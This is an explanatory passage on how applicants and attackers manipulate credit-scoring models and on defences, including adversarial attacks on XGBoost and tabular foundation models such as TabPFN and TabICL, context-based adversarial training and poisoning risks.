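Limiting repeated applications slows down attempts to learn a model's rules by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues describe a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. A limit on each phone number might not have prevented this, because 30 numbers with one application each per week would still provide 390 decisions in 13 weeks. A lender would need to link applications from different numbers, for example by device or bank account.

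Limits on attempts don't stop an attacker who can develop the attack on another model. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked an XGBoost model that caught 67.9% of bad Lending Club loans. A direct attack reduced this rate to 10.3%, and an attack computed on the neural network VIME reduced it to 10.2% without querying XGBoost. However, VIME was trained on the same lender's loans, and few applicants could obtain such data.

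Monitoring can reveal manipulation that nobody anticipated. For example, a lender could verify the incomes of a random sample of applicants. If 5% of 400 applicants had misstated their income, the estimated rate of misstatement would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the lender could notice a large increase without waiting months for defaults.

Retraining can then correct the model, but people may respond to each new rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, one highly predictive but easy to fake. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining removed almost all the weight from the faked behaviour and reduced the error to about 1,490. People then stopped faking it, so the next retraining restored the weight and the error returned to about 4,200. The rules were still alternating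 after 1,000 rounds. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of 6.9.

The researchers chose these settings to show how much harm manipulation can do, so the gap does not indicate how much harm it usually does. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, retraining on data from all previous rounds reduced the error from 3,961 to 4.4 after three rounds, compared with 1.9 for the manipulation-aware rule. A bank that retrains should therefore keep older data, although fraud it missed may still be mislabeled in that data.

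### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models could make it easier to add examples of a new tactic. A developer trains such a model once on many artificial tables. A bank then gives it each new application along with a context, which is a set of past loans with known outcomes. The model predicts from these examples without changing its weights, so the bank can update it by editing the context.

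Djilani and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, with up to 10,000 Lending Club loans as context. They altered only bad loans and required every altered record to be valid. Under the combined attack CAA, the share of bad loans that TabPFN caught fell from 59.7% to 9.0%. TabPFN was about as vulnerable as XGBoost and more vulnerable than a random forest, which still caught 27.5%.

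Their defence puts adversarial examples in the context. The program divides the context into five parts and attacks the loans in one part while the other four serve as context. It replaces the attacked loans with their altered versions, keeps the true labels and moves on to the next part. It repeats the process up to 20 times, starting from the original loans each time so that the changes don't accumulate. For comparison, the researchers also used adversarial examples to adjust the models' weights.

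The table shows the percentage of bad loans caught. The test attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the attacks used to build the defences.

| Defence | TabPFN, no attack | TabPFN, CAPGD | TabPFN, CAA | TabICL, no attack | TabICL, CAPGD | TabICL, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Weights adjusted with CAA | 62.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 | 54.4 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
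| Context altered with CAPGD | 55.8 | 42.0 | 14.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 20.8 |
| Context altered with CAA | 60.4 | 49.3 | 41.2 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 39.6 |

Altering the context with CAA worked much better than adjusting the weights, and it barely affected honest applicants. TabPFN's ROC AUC on clean data fell from 0.712 to 0.710, and the published precision and recall imply that the share of good borrowers refused rose by about one percentage point, from roughly 30%.

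The choice of training attack mattered. With a context altered by CAPGD, TabPFN caught 42.0% of bad loans under a CAPGD attack but only 14.7% under a CAA attack.

Under CAA, the best version still performed much worse than the adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer networks, though much better than VIME. The foundation models gave more consistent results across the credit, phishing and hospital data.

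A bank would also need to keep the model's context confidential. An attacker with the exact context reduced the share of bad loans TabPFN caught to 9.2%, but one with a tenth of it reduced the share only to 46.0%. Attackers can also use these models to develop attacks on other models. Attacks developed on TabPFN reduced the share of bad loans XGBoost caught from 67.9% to 32.7%.

False records in the context are another risk because they can affect decisions as soon as the bank adds them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, using several kinds of poisoned data and distorted inputs. Under one kind of poisoning, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.828, while XGBoost's fell from 0.828 to 0.782. TabPFN also had the higher average in the other tests, but these tests used general disturbances, not attempts to get a particular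 loan approved.
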